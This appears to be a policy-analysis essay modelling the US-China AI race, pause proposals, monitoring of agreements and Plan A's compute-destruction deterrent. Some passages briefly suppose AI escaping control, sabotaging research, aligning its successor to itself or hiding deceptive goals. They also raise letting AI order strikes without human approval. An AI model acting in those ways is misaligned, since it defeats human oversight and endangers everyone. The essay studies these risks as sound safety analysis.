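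Other tests suggest a smaller and narrowing gap. Britain's AI Security Institute found that, on cyber skills, DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, performed like leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Both Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026, though that compares types of release, not countries.

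The disagreement grew in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Analysts quoted in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) thought the model could narrow the gap to weeks. The American and British institutes then tested it on finding and exploiting software flaws. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and the leading American models 76 percent. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. CAISI cautions that its estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability rests on this one benchmark. The commentator thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, judged the model at least four months behind overall, and probably six.

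The gap between two developers can look very different when measured in scores rather than time. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found a gap of only 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models. A gap that small could still represent months of work, especially on a test that the best models have nearly mastered.

All the estimates in months are raw leads, and they mostly compare released models, so they miss anything that developers keep to themselves.

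### Distillation, theft and access to chips

There is good evidence that Chinese developers distill American models, but less evidence of how much they gain from it. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation by developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture.

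Some outside researchers partly agree. Michiel Bakker of MIT and Google DeepMind thought distillation alone couldn't explain the results, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. thezvi thinks distillation clearly contributed but explains nowhere near all of them. These views make it less likely that Chinese research is as weak as Gan's fitted model implies, and a stronger follower would catch up sooner. They don't refute Gan's 80 percent figure, because diffusion also includes published methods and stolen secrets.

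The formula might not apply if the follower stole the leader's best model. Gan's diffusion closes the gap gradually, but theft would close it at once. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to stop a determined state from stealing their models, so if they raced to superhuman AI, China might have it almost immediately afterwards. If the companies slowed down and used the time to improve their security, the American lead when they reached superhuman AI could be larger than if they had raced.

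The United States has also moved to limit Chinese developers' own research. Since 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule has required licences for overseas data centres that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing power. The Business Times puts the threshold at roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Export controls already restricted sales of such chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent them abroad. Operators already supplying these services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

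Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents much of its training compute overseas. A person with knowledge of its operations said the company expects the time between major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses that access completely. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then not appear until the middle of 2027. This is one unnamed person's account of a worst case, and Moonshot is already looking for compute in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Doubling the time between releases also wouldn't necessarily halve the rate of progress, since each release could be a bigger advance.

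Safeguards against distillation also seem to be having an effect. A source told The Business Times that they were part of the reason Z.AI had not released its flagship GLM-5.5 on schedule, and that the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot has responded to the safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI by distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. So a few companies can only partly reduce diffusion if others leave their models easier to copy.

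Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the safeguards would have an effect sooner than limits on compute, because developers use other models' outputs mainly to refine a model they have already trained. Limits on compute matter more for the large training runs that produce new flagship models. In Gan's terms, the United States is using both levers, but nobody has yet measured how much either has changed China's catch-up time.

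The effect on China as a whole will depend on its fastest remaining developer. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while others combine Nvidia chips with Chinese ones. DeepSeek and Z.AI have been working with Huawei on systems that use its processors. If either can train a leading model on those systems, a long delay at Moonshot would add little to the American lead.

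## What a one-sided slowdown does to total risk

If China would need about a year to catch up, the United States could spend part of that year slowing its own companies. A loss of control in either country would be a catastrophe for both, so the total risk includes the danger from both American and Chinese AI. A slowdown could make American AI safer but also give less safe Chinese AI time to advance. In Gan's simulations, the net effect depends mainly on when the delay comes and whether the follower remains dangerous after the leader has finished.

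### Proposals for pacing the frontier

In late July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Axios counted more than 1,200 signatures, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The signers acknowledged that competition prevents any company from slowing down alone. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, though they did not ask for one to begin immediately.

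Anthropic had similarly argued in June that a pause by a single company would only change who leads (Quartz, 2026). It said a credible slowdown would need several well-funded developers in different countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check the others. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI was more hopeful, and expected voluntary slowdowns to become common until developers had shared safety standards (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

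Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. Anthropic would immediately give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Until that last step succeeded, the slowdown would be one-sided. Companies would keep training models during the slowdown but take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

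Amodei's November proposals for legislation were more specific. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor. He still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The commentator thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei presents the proposed measures as a minimum.

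Anthropic already keeps new frontier models out of capability research for 14 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It has also postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei considers that a substantial delay, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project describes four kinds of rule that a government could impose:

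- a pause on improving models, including those a company uses only internally, which a government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on customers
- minimum compute shares, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leave 5 percent for capability research
- a lag on research models, so that companies may use an AI for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier, for example
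- a risk ceiling, under which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government requires it to stay below a limit such as 1 percent a month.

Amodei's waiting period is a lag of the third kind, but much shorter.

These rules add time at different points in the takeoff. A pause adds all of its time at the capability level companies have reached when it begins. Fixed compute shares apply throughout but add most of their time early. Under Gan's formula for progress, a 5 percent research share stretches the takeoff from 18 months to about 33, and 14 of the 15 extra months come in the first half of the capability index. By the second half, the developer has about five times as much compute as it would have had at the same point on the index in a full-speed takeoff, which makes up for much of the smaller share.

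A lag has the opposite pattern. While progress is slow, researchers lose little by using a nine-month-old model, since it is nearly as good as the newest one. Once progress is fast, the old model is far weaker. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage because the rule has the most effect if takeoff is fast and little if it is slow. A constant risk ceiling also delays development mainly toward the end, because the hazard stays low until the last few months.

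### The argument from a less careful rival

The main objection to a one-sided slowdown assumes that the rival will not slow down, that it is less careful than the leader, and that whoever arrives first settles the outcome. If all three are true, each month of its lead that the leader gives up makes it more likely that the less careful side decides how the takeoff ends.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute the argument even on grounds of national self-interest. They start with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume and lower two of them. The payoff when both countries race is lower because of the danger of catastrophe, and the payoff to a country that races alone is lower because winning might not give it control over the loser.

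| A country's choice | Its rival's choice | Payoff on the racing view | Revised payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Race | Hold back | 4 | 3 |
| Hold back | Race | 0 | 0 |
| Race | Race | 2 | 1 |

On the racing view, a country does better by racing, whether or not its rival races. With the revised payoffs, racing gains nothing if the rival holds back but is still better if the rival races. A country that could not influence its rival would therefore race if it had any doubt that the rival would hold back.

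The case against racing then depends on the claim that a country's racing makes its rival more likely to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the payoffs only as a ranking, but if we take them literally, we can calculate how strong this influence must be. Suppose the rival races with probability *p* if the country holds back and *q* if it races. The expected payoff is 3(1 − *p*) for holding back and 3 − 2*q* for racing, so holding back is better when *q* is more than 1.5 times *p*. If *p* is 20 percent, racing is a mistake if it raises the rival's chance of racing above 30 percent. If *p* is above two thirds, racing is always better in this game.

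Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think no country is certain to race, so they do not say what its rival should do if one were. In 2025 they saw little sign of an all-out race because governments were investing little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open-weight. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still thought in October 2026 that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence. But a trailing country that is not racing might start if the leader stopped and it had a chance to take the lead.

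China might also distrust an American slowdown. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) reports Chinese concern that American calls to slow down are a coordinated attempt to stop China from catching up. Amodei's support for tighter limits on chip exports makes that suspicion easier to understand. The AI Futures Project, however, thinks China might follow an American slowdown because China also wants AI development to be safe.

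A country that holds back could also threaten to sabotage the AI projects of a rival that does not. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter each other from building superintelligence in this way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might delay superintelligence but could also lead to military escalation. Deterrence would become less effective as better algorithms and chips reduced the need for large, visible data centres.

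A rival that refuses to slow down may still lose speed when the leader pauses, because it has less to copy. In Gan's model, the follower covers only 0.058 of the capability index during the leader's 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff. It would have covered about 0.16 if it had stayed six months behind a leader at full speed. This result supports the AI Futures Project's claim that slowing the United States also slows China, though the size of the effect depends on the assumption that China gets most of its progress from diffusion.

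Gan also assumes the second premise, that the rival is less careful. In the model, the follower gains safety knowledge at half the leader's full-speed rate. Yet when both countries race, the leader's AI accounts for 67 of the 80 percentage points of total risk and the follower's for only 13, because the leader reaches the dangerous levels first. So being more careful than the follower is not enough to make the leader safe.

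Racing also makes it harder for developers to act carefully. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw on a model by Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe only while the AI's capability stays below the highest level the developer can handle safely. Tests for deception or hidden goals can show that the AI is about to exceed that level, but they are of little use if competition prevents the developer from stopping.

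The third premise is that the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it can dominate every other country. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be enough. The leader might need AI many generations ahead of its rival's, and the rival could steal the leading model or attack the data centres before the gap grew that large. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

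The best reply to these doubts is that rapid self-improvement can turn a lead of a few months into a large gap in capability. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that this speed also makes a loss of control more likely, and if control is lost, neither country gains the advantage. Even if the first powerful AI were aligned, a country that expected to lose the race might start a war to prevent that, and the winner's leaders could misuse their power.

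### Total risk when the follower keeps racing

Gan simulates a follower that starts six months behind the leader and never slows down. Only the leader's policy varies. The takeoff ends in both countries when either reaches top-expert-dominating AI.

| Leader's policy | Total risk | From the leader's AI | From the follower's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 67 points | 13 points |
| 12-month pause, research compute moved to safety | 29% | 19 | 10 |
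| 12-month pause, all compute to customers | 71% | 53 | 18 |
| 5% research, 25% safety | 41% | 11 | 31 |
| 0.85% research, 25% safety | 67% | 4 | 64 |
| Full-speed research, 25% safety | 57% | 41 | 16 |

The last two columns give the chance that each country's AI causes the first catastrophe. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

The 12-month pause with safety research does best. Gan counts no danger from the follower until it reaches the Automated Coder, and the follower needs the whole pause to get there. During the pause, the leader builds up safety knowledge and quadruples its compute. When the leader restarts, it can complete the takeoff in about 11 months instead of 18 and leave the follower behind again. A joint pause of the same length would lower the total risk only a little further, to 27 percent.

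The timing is extremely tight, though, because the follower catches up just as the leader restarts. If Chinese research is as strong as the American advantage in compute suggests, China would need only eight or nine months to catch up, and a 12-month pause would lose the lead. If the leader halved diffusion before pausing, a 12-month pause would leave a total risk of 25 percent, and the leader would have time to extend the pause to about 15 months, which would lower the risk to 18 percent.

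How the companies use their compute during the pause affects total risk more than these adjustments do. If they use all of it to serve customers, total risk falls only to 71 percent. This kind of pause is the simplest for a government to enforce, and the AI Futures Project suggests it as a stopgap. The project would like to allow safety research too, but regulators may find it difficult to tell safety research from capability research. In Gan's simulation, solving that problem lowers total risk by 42 percentage points.

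As a partial solution, the AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the results of their required safety research and most of the code. A company that used that compute for capability research would then share any discovery with its competitors. The minimum share of compute could start at about 5 percent and rise to 25 percent once the system seemed to work. Even then, the organisation assumes that the safety research might advance capability as much as another 5 percent of compute would. Gan's 41 percent figure for minimum compute shares does not account for this capability gain.

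Slowing down further can raise total risk. When the leader puts 25 percent of its compute into safety, cutting research from 5 to 0.85 percent raises total risk from 41 to 67 percent. The leader's own AI becomes much safer, but the follower stays close behind and reaches the dangerous levels too.

Much of the benefit of minimum compute shares comes from safety research. If safety research stays at its usual 5 percent share, the best constant share for capability research is 2.5 percent, and total risk is 57 percent. Raising the safety share to 25 percent without slowing capability research gives the same total risk. A government could therefore reduce risk as much by requiring more safety research as by cutting capability research to a twentieth, and it would keep its full lead.

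All these figures assume the leader's own full-speed takeoff has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If that chance were 25 percent, the total risk when both countries race would be 28 percent, and a slowdown could remove much less risk.

### Why a ceiling and a lag can raise total risk

When Gan ignores the follower, a risk ceiling lowers the leader's risk from 75 to 65 percent, and a lag on research models lowers it to 68 percent. But with the follower racing, the ceiling raises total risk from 80 to 97 percent, and the lag raises it to 87 percent.

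Since cumulative hazards add up across developers, subtracting the leader's hazard from the total shows how much the follower contributes.

| Leader's policy | Leader's cumulative hazard | Follower's cumulative hazard | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 1.39 | about 0.2 | 80% |
| Lag on research models | 1.14 | about 0.9 | 87% |
| Risk ceiling | 1.05 | about 2.5 | 97% |

The ceiling removes about a quarter of the leader's hazard but makes the follower's more than ten times as large. Both rules hold the leader back late in the takeoff, when its AI is already very capable. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the gap each month, so it moves the follower through the most dangerous levels with no ceiling of its own and less safety knowledge. During an early pause, diffusion moves the follower only towards the Automated Coder, which is much less dangerous.

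The leader also loses most of its time to respond. In a full-speed race, the follower needs at least 9.9 months to catch up whenever the leader stops. That minimum falls to 3.9 months under the lag and 1.5 months under the ceiling.

The AI Futures Project recognises part of this problem. It generally prefers to delay late, but says that spending more time at lower capability levels might be better if companies cannot prevent theft and distillation of their models. It also warns that monthly assessments of a company may miss how its progress affects other developers. An assessor who counted the danger from everyone who copies a model might tell the company to pause earlier, before it built a model that would be so dangerous if copied.

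Gan's results are weaker evidence against the lag than they seem. The model leaves out two benefits that the AI Futures Project expects. A lag would delay the point at which AI could sabotage research or align its successor to itself, and it would let the public use new models before companies used them to speed up research. Amodei's 60 to 90 days is also much shorter than nine months, so a lag of that length would probably help the leader less but also expose it less to the follower.

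Better security could change the result for both rules. If the leader kept its strongest models secret and protected them well, a late slowdown would be less dangerous. A government considering a ceiling should therefore first find out how well its companies can protect their models.

### Judgments about spending the lead

*AI 2040* compares several strategies besides its recommended international agreement. As Timewell summarises them, Plan B is to sabotage China's AI projects, Plan C is to use some of the American lead for safety, and Plan D is to race at full speed. The AI Futures Project judges that a year of breathing room would substantially reduce the risk if the United States used it wisely. It also estimates that the risk is lower under Plan C+, a version of Plan C, than under Plan D.

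In the AI Futures Project's worked example, regulation lowers the risk from 75 to around 40 percent. This is close to Gan's 41 percent for minimum compute shares, but the risk is distributed differently among developers. The AI Futures Project assigns all of its 40 percent to three frontier companies and none to a Chinese developer outside the system. In Gan's simulation, most of the 41 percent comes from the follower.

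Nor are the two figures independent estimates, since Gan fitted the value of safety research to that example.

The AI Futures Project also expects the government to change course as it learns more. The United States could tighten its rules if China adopted similar ones, or speed up again if Chinese dominance looked imminent. Gan's leader follows a fixed policy, so it cannot respond this way. The option to speed up makes a slowdown less likely to lose the lead, but only if the government notices the threat in time and the AI is still safe enough to develop quickly.

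### Whether the first arrival ends the danger

The 29 percent figure for a 12-month pause depends on Gan's assumption that danger ends in both countries as soon as one of them reaches top-expert-dominating AI. This could happen if the leader used its AI to stop a dangerous Chinese project or to defend the world against it. If the follower instead continues until it has built the same kind of AI, the total risk with the pause is 94 percent.

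This is a problem for people who want a one-sided slowdown because they doubt that arriving first is decisive. If a small lead does not let the leader control its rival, it may not let the leader protect anyone from the rival's AI either. Most of the benefit of the pause would then disappear, although racing would not solve the problem, since total risk at full speed would be 99 percent.

The assumption also changes which policy is best. If both countries complete the takeoff, the 5 percent research share with extra safety leaves a risk of 86 percent, and the 0.85 percent share leaves 67 percent. The slowest policy now does much better than the pause. After a pause, the leader moves ahead quickly, and diffusion speeds the follower through the dangerous levels. A leader that stays slow gives the follower less to copy and more time for its own safety research.

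For the 0.85 percent share, it makes no difference whether the first arrival ends the danger, because the two countries finish at almost the same time. This also leaves the leader with no lead at the end. A government that cared only about avoiding catastrophe might accept this, but one that also feared Chinese dominance probably would not.

Reality could easily fall between the two assumptions. A leader with very capable AI might detect some escaped systems, help other countries improve their defences or persuade China to stop, without removing all the danger. The total risk after a 12-month pause would then be between 29 and 94 percent, if Gan's other inputs are right.

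When both countries complete the takeoff, the follower's safety knowledge matters much more. Gan compares three levels of it.

| Leader's policy | Follower learns half as fast as the leader's full-speed rate | Follower learns at that rate | Follower learns half as fast but adopts half of the leader's safety progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 94% | 62% | 47% |
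| 7.7% research, 25% safety | 90% | 51% | 35% |

A pause by itself lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, and so does sharing safety knowledge while both countries race. Together they lower it by 52 points, from 99 to 47 percent. During a pause, the leader learns much more that the follower could use, and the follower has more time to apply it before its own AI becomes dangerous.

The publication rule that the AI Futures Project proposes for enforcing minimum safety shares could therefore have a second benefit, because Chinese developers could read the results too. But companies could withhold code that revealed how their models work, and some safety methods may be hard to use without that code. Chinese developers would also have to spend compute on applying what they read, and they might be reluctant to do so while trying to catch up.

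## Whether rivals can keep a joint slowdown

A one-sided pause has to end before the follower catches up, which takes 12 months in Gan's example. If both countries pause capability research and continue safety research, the gap between them stays fixed and the pause can last longer.

| Length of the joint pause | Total risk |
|---|---|
| No pause | 80% |
| 12 months | 27% |
| 24 months | 7% |
| 36 months | 2.3% |
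| 48 months | 1.5% |

At 12 months, a joint pause is barely safer than a one-sided one, but it can continue.

For these figures, Gan assumes that the first arrival ends the danger in both countries. If it does not, a 24-month joint pause leaves a risk of 79 percent. Gan also assumes that a given advance is no more dangerous when it happens quickly. But compute grows 16-fold during a 24-month pause, so by Gan's formula a full-speed takeoff afterwards would last about 6.5 months instead of 18.

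### The agreement game

Either country could resume research in secret. Gan models the temptation to do so as a game in which each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at another 4. The two share control equally if both pause or both advance, and a country that advances alone gets all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

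| A country's choice | Its rival's choice | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance | Pause | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Pause | Pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Advance | Advance | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Pause | Advance | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Each country does better by advancing, whatever its rival does, but both prefer a joint pause to a race. Gan chose the values for illustration and has no evidence of how governments would weigh survival against control.

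Monitoring can change the outcome. Suppose it uncovers a secret advance at an average rate of *m* times a month. The chance of discovery within *w* months is then 1 − exp(−*mw*), where *w* is the response window, the time a country has to answer a secret advance before it is too late. For an advance by the follower, Gan sets the window to the follower's catch-up time minus the leader's restart time, which gives 12 months at the beginning if the leader can restart at once. Gan simply assumes that the window for an advance by the leader is also 12 months.

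If discovery comes in time, the country that kept its promise resumes development and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. The threat to resume is credible because continuing to wait would pay only 0.6. A cheat therefore gets 1.0 if discovered and 3.2 otherwise, while keeping the agreement pays 2.5. Cheating does not pay if

1.0 + 2.2 × exp(−*mw*) ≤ 2.5,

which means that *mw* must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. With a 12-month window, *m* has to be at least 0.032 a month, which gives a 32 percent chance of discovery in time.

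The burden of monitoring must also be low enough for both countries to accept. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and a country that refuses the agreement gets 1.0 from the race. Both therefore accept only if 2.5 − 27*m* is at least 1.0, so *m* can be no higher than 0.0556. *m* can meet both limits as long as the response window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

A 32 percent chance of discovery is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a country that cheated anyway would go undetected 68 percent of the time. Cutting that to 10 percent at the start of the pause would require an *m* of about 0.19, more than three times what either country would pay. A government that doubted its rival's rationality could therefore find an agreement too risky even if it satisfied Gan's conditions.

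Even with adequate monitoring, both countries might race, because each would want to advance if it expected the other to. The monitoring cost also includes only resources, not the risk to a country's security from being monitored. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to check compliance can create this risk.

### A response window that shrinks

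Because chips keep arriving during the pause, a follower that cheats later can close the same capability gap in less time. Gan considers a pause planned to last 36 months.

| Months into the pause | Response window | Monitoring needed per month | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
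| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth, even though the leader's capability lead has not changed. The size of the lead, which inspectors can see, is therefore a poor predictor of how long the agreement can last.

A shorter pause avoids part of this problem because a follower that starts cheating near the end has too little time to overtake before the leader resumes on schedule. On Gan's numbers, a pause planned for up to about 25 months would enter this final period before month 18.9, so both countries might keep it to the end. The follower might still cheat to narrow the gap before the restart, an incentive that Gan's payoffs don't include.

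The incentive to cheat also depends on what a country gains by overtaking. In Gan's simulation, a follower that advances secretly from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but a leader that restarts after the full 36 months still reaches top-expert-dominating AI first. This follower would therefore gain little from cheating if all that mattered was who reached that level first. The game fits a rivalry in which even a temporary lead is valuable, perhaps because a country could use it for a cyberattack.

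### What makes an agreement last

The date at which support ends is sensitive to almost every input.

| Change to the example | Last month at which both countries would support the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
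| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower's own research runs at 0.27 of the leader's speed instead of 0.13 | 8.0 |
| Follower's own research runs at 0.42 of the leader's speed | 2.5 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | never |

With cheaper monitoring, the planned end of the pause sets the limit. A developer that starts cheating after month 31.8 would not have time to overtake its rivals before the pause ends.

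Matched safety research makes cooperation safer by lowering the total risk of a 36-month pause from 2.3 to 1.6 percent, or by about a third. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10 percent risk in the game, which raises the payoff from a joint pause to 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so a window of 5.4 months is enough. The countries would have to verify each other's safety research, but the extra burden might be small if the same inspections covered it.

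Rivals that are more evenly matched have less time to respond, because a follower that relies less on diffusion catches up sooner. If China's research were about a third as fast as America's, as its share of compute suggests, support would end between month 2.5 and month 8. The original figure of 18.9 therefore depends heavily on the assumption that China gets most of its progress from diffusion.

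When countries are equally capable, any secret advance immediately puts the one that cheats ahead. According to Gan, whether they can keep a pause then depends on how large a lead would be decisive. If a decisive lead equals 12 months of full-speed progress, equal rivals can keep a pause until month 12.4. If it equals six months, they cannot keep one at all, though halving the cost of monitoring could make an agreement possible.

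An expected American victory would also make an agreement harder to keep. If a race would leave the leader with 55 percent of control instead of half, the follower has less to gain from cooperating, and support ends at month 10.8. At 60 percent, it ends at month 2.9. A wider lead could offset this by giving the leader longer to respond, but Gan does not model the two effects together.

### When the threat to resume is not credible

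The game's risks are much lower than those in Gan's simulations, where a race has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. If racing were that dangerous in the game, a country that discovered cheating would prefer to keep waiting. Racing could win back control worth 2, but with a 20 percent chance of survival the expected gain is only 0.4, and the extra development alone would lower the country's payoff by 0.6. The rival knows this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it from cheating.

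Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable. After 6.1 months, the threat to race becomes credible, and both countries support the agreement until month 10.4. For the first six months, they would need another reason to keep it.

If the leader's full-speed risk is only 25 percent, the threat to resume racing is credible from the start, but both countries gain less from avoiding a race. They would pay for enough monitoring only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring cost half as much. Gan's agreement therefore works best when a race is dangerous enough to be worth avoiding but not so dangerous that neither country would resume it.

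### Restraint without an agreement

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether two profit-seeking firms could restrain each other without a government. The firms can pause and resume at any time, unlike those in *Racing to Ruin*, which stopped permanently.

Safety research sets a threshold that rises at a constant speed *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard depends on how far that firm's capability exceeds the threshold, and it continues during a pause until the threshold catches up. Pacing firms advance with the threshold.

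A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's. Take *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5. If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of 1, compared with 0.5 if both pace. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing as costly as the actual, changing one does:

- **Below 0.5**, racing is an equilibrium. In equilibria where firms respond only to current capabilities and safety, they cannot keep pacing together, because the extra profit outweighs the danger.
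- **Between 0.5 and 1**, racing and pacing are both equilibria. The firms would prefer to pace, but a firm that slows down against a determined racer gives up more in profit growth than it saves in risk.
- **Above 1**, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not. A firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing.

In general, the two cutoffs are (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*. Faster safety research favours pacing because the firms have less growth to give up. More patient firms are also more willing to pace, since they care more about the high hazards later in a race.

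In this model, whether firms pace also depends on where they start. If capability is already far above the safety threshold, waiting for safety to catch up takes a long time and is dangerous throughout, so even firms that would pace from a safer starting point race instead. Firms that put off a slowdown can therefore reach a point where they no longer restrain themselves.

Between the two cutoffs, firms can sustain pacing if each threatens to race permanently once the other stops pacing. High risk helps sustain pacing here, whereas in Gan's game it can break the agreement. This is largely because a country that advances alone in Gan's game may take all the strategic control, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms gain only higher profits, which last until a disaster.

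Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm's progress becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only when it deploys a model, after a fixed lag. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival reacts. With the values above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard above the threshold, their formula gives the longest lag that still allows pacing:

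| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 units of time |
| 0.75 | 0.27 units of time |
| 0.9 | 0.61 units of time |

Firms cannot sustain pacing when the hazard is below 0.5, however short the lag, but they can sustain it with any lag when the hazard is 1 or higher. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could effectively shorten the lag by revealing progress before deployment. This would give the embedded evaluators in Amodei's proposal a use besides finding dangerous models.

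### Plan A and stored-up compute

Plan A, the international deal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is much more ambitious than a two-year pause. The project presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, after an agreement in 2029, the United States and China let AI improve slowly until it matches top human experts in 2035, then hold it there until 2040.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the organisation, explains the plan's four principles in the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Countries would slow AI research to buy time, publish what happens in their research data centres, let other companies and countries catch up, and make the progress reversible in case the deal collapses. Each country would regulate its own companies, and everyone could check what the others were doing.

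Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes a system that would require chip factories, buyers and data centres to register with governments and accept inspections. Kokotajlo thinks this is feasible because about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. The initial equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add between 0.1 and 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. If these estimates are right, money may be less of an obstacle than Gan's example implies, though the game's cost units cannot be converted into dollars.

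Plan A deliberately allows compute to grow. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, argues that progress through extra chips is easier to control than progress through better algorithms, because a secret project can copy an algorithm but must physically obtain chips. Extra compute also lets developers use safer, less efficient designs, such as AI that reasons in readable text.

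But the same compute would make a renewed race much faster. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* uses the plan's own estimates, in which compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If every tenfold increase makes a takeoff five times as fast, a takeoff would be 25 times as fast in 2033 and about 600 times as fast in 2040. A year-long takeoff would then take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A country that broke the deal could also immediately use any powerful algorithms the others had discovered but banned.

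The plan would enforce the slowdown through mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. Chips would also need regular encrypted permission from the rival to keep running. If the deal collapsed, each side would destroy its own new data centres, or the rival would destroy them. Both would still have protected stocks of chips, divided between them in roughly the same proportion as before the deal.

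*Five counterintuitive insights* justifies the odd locations by arguing that neither country could realistically defend its data centres there, so each would be more likely to destroy its own than to fight over them.

In Gan's terms, destroying the new compute would undo the shrinking of the response window. From 2034, Plan A also slows compute growth to one doubling every one to three years, so the window would shrink more gradually than in Gan's example. But the plan lets China catch up in algorithms and compute, which works against the plan's stability because more equal rivals have shorter windows.

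### Would countries destroy their own data centres?

Forethought mainly doubts whether the injured country would carry out its threat. Suppose the United States breaks the deal. If China destroys the American data centres, it will lose its own data centres too, and American developers may already have copied their best models elsewhere. China would also lose relative strength, because its share of compute in Plan A is larger than its share of the protected stocks. China might therefore prefer to race. Gan's threat to resume development fails for a similar reason when a race is too dangerous.

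The damage could go far beyond data centres. A country with factories full of robots could quickly build new chips, so Forethought argues that its rivals would have to destroy those factories as well. By then, the factories might make up most of the physical economy.

If a takeoff lasts days, a rival may also lose before it can detect cheating or decide how to respond. Forethought suggests letting very reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but no person could then stop a response to a false alarm.

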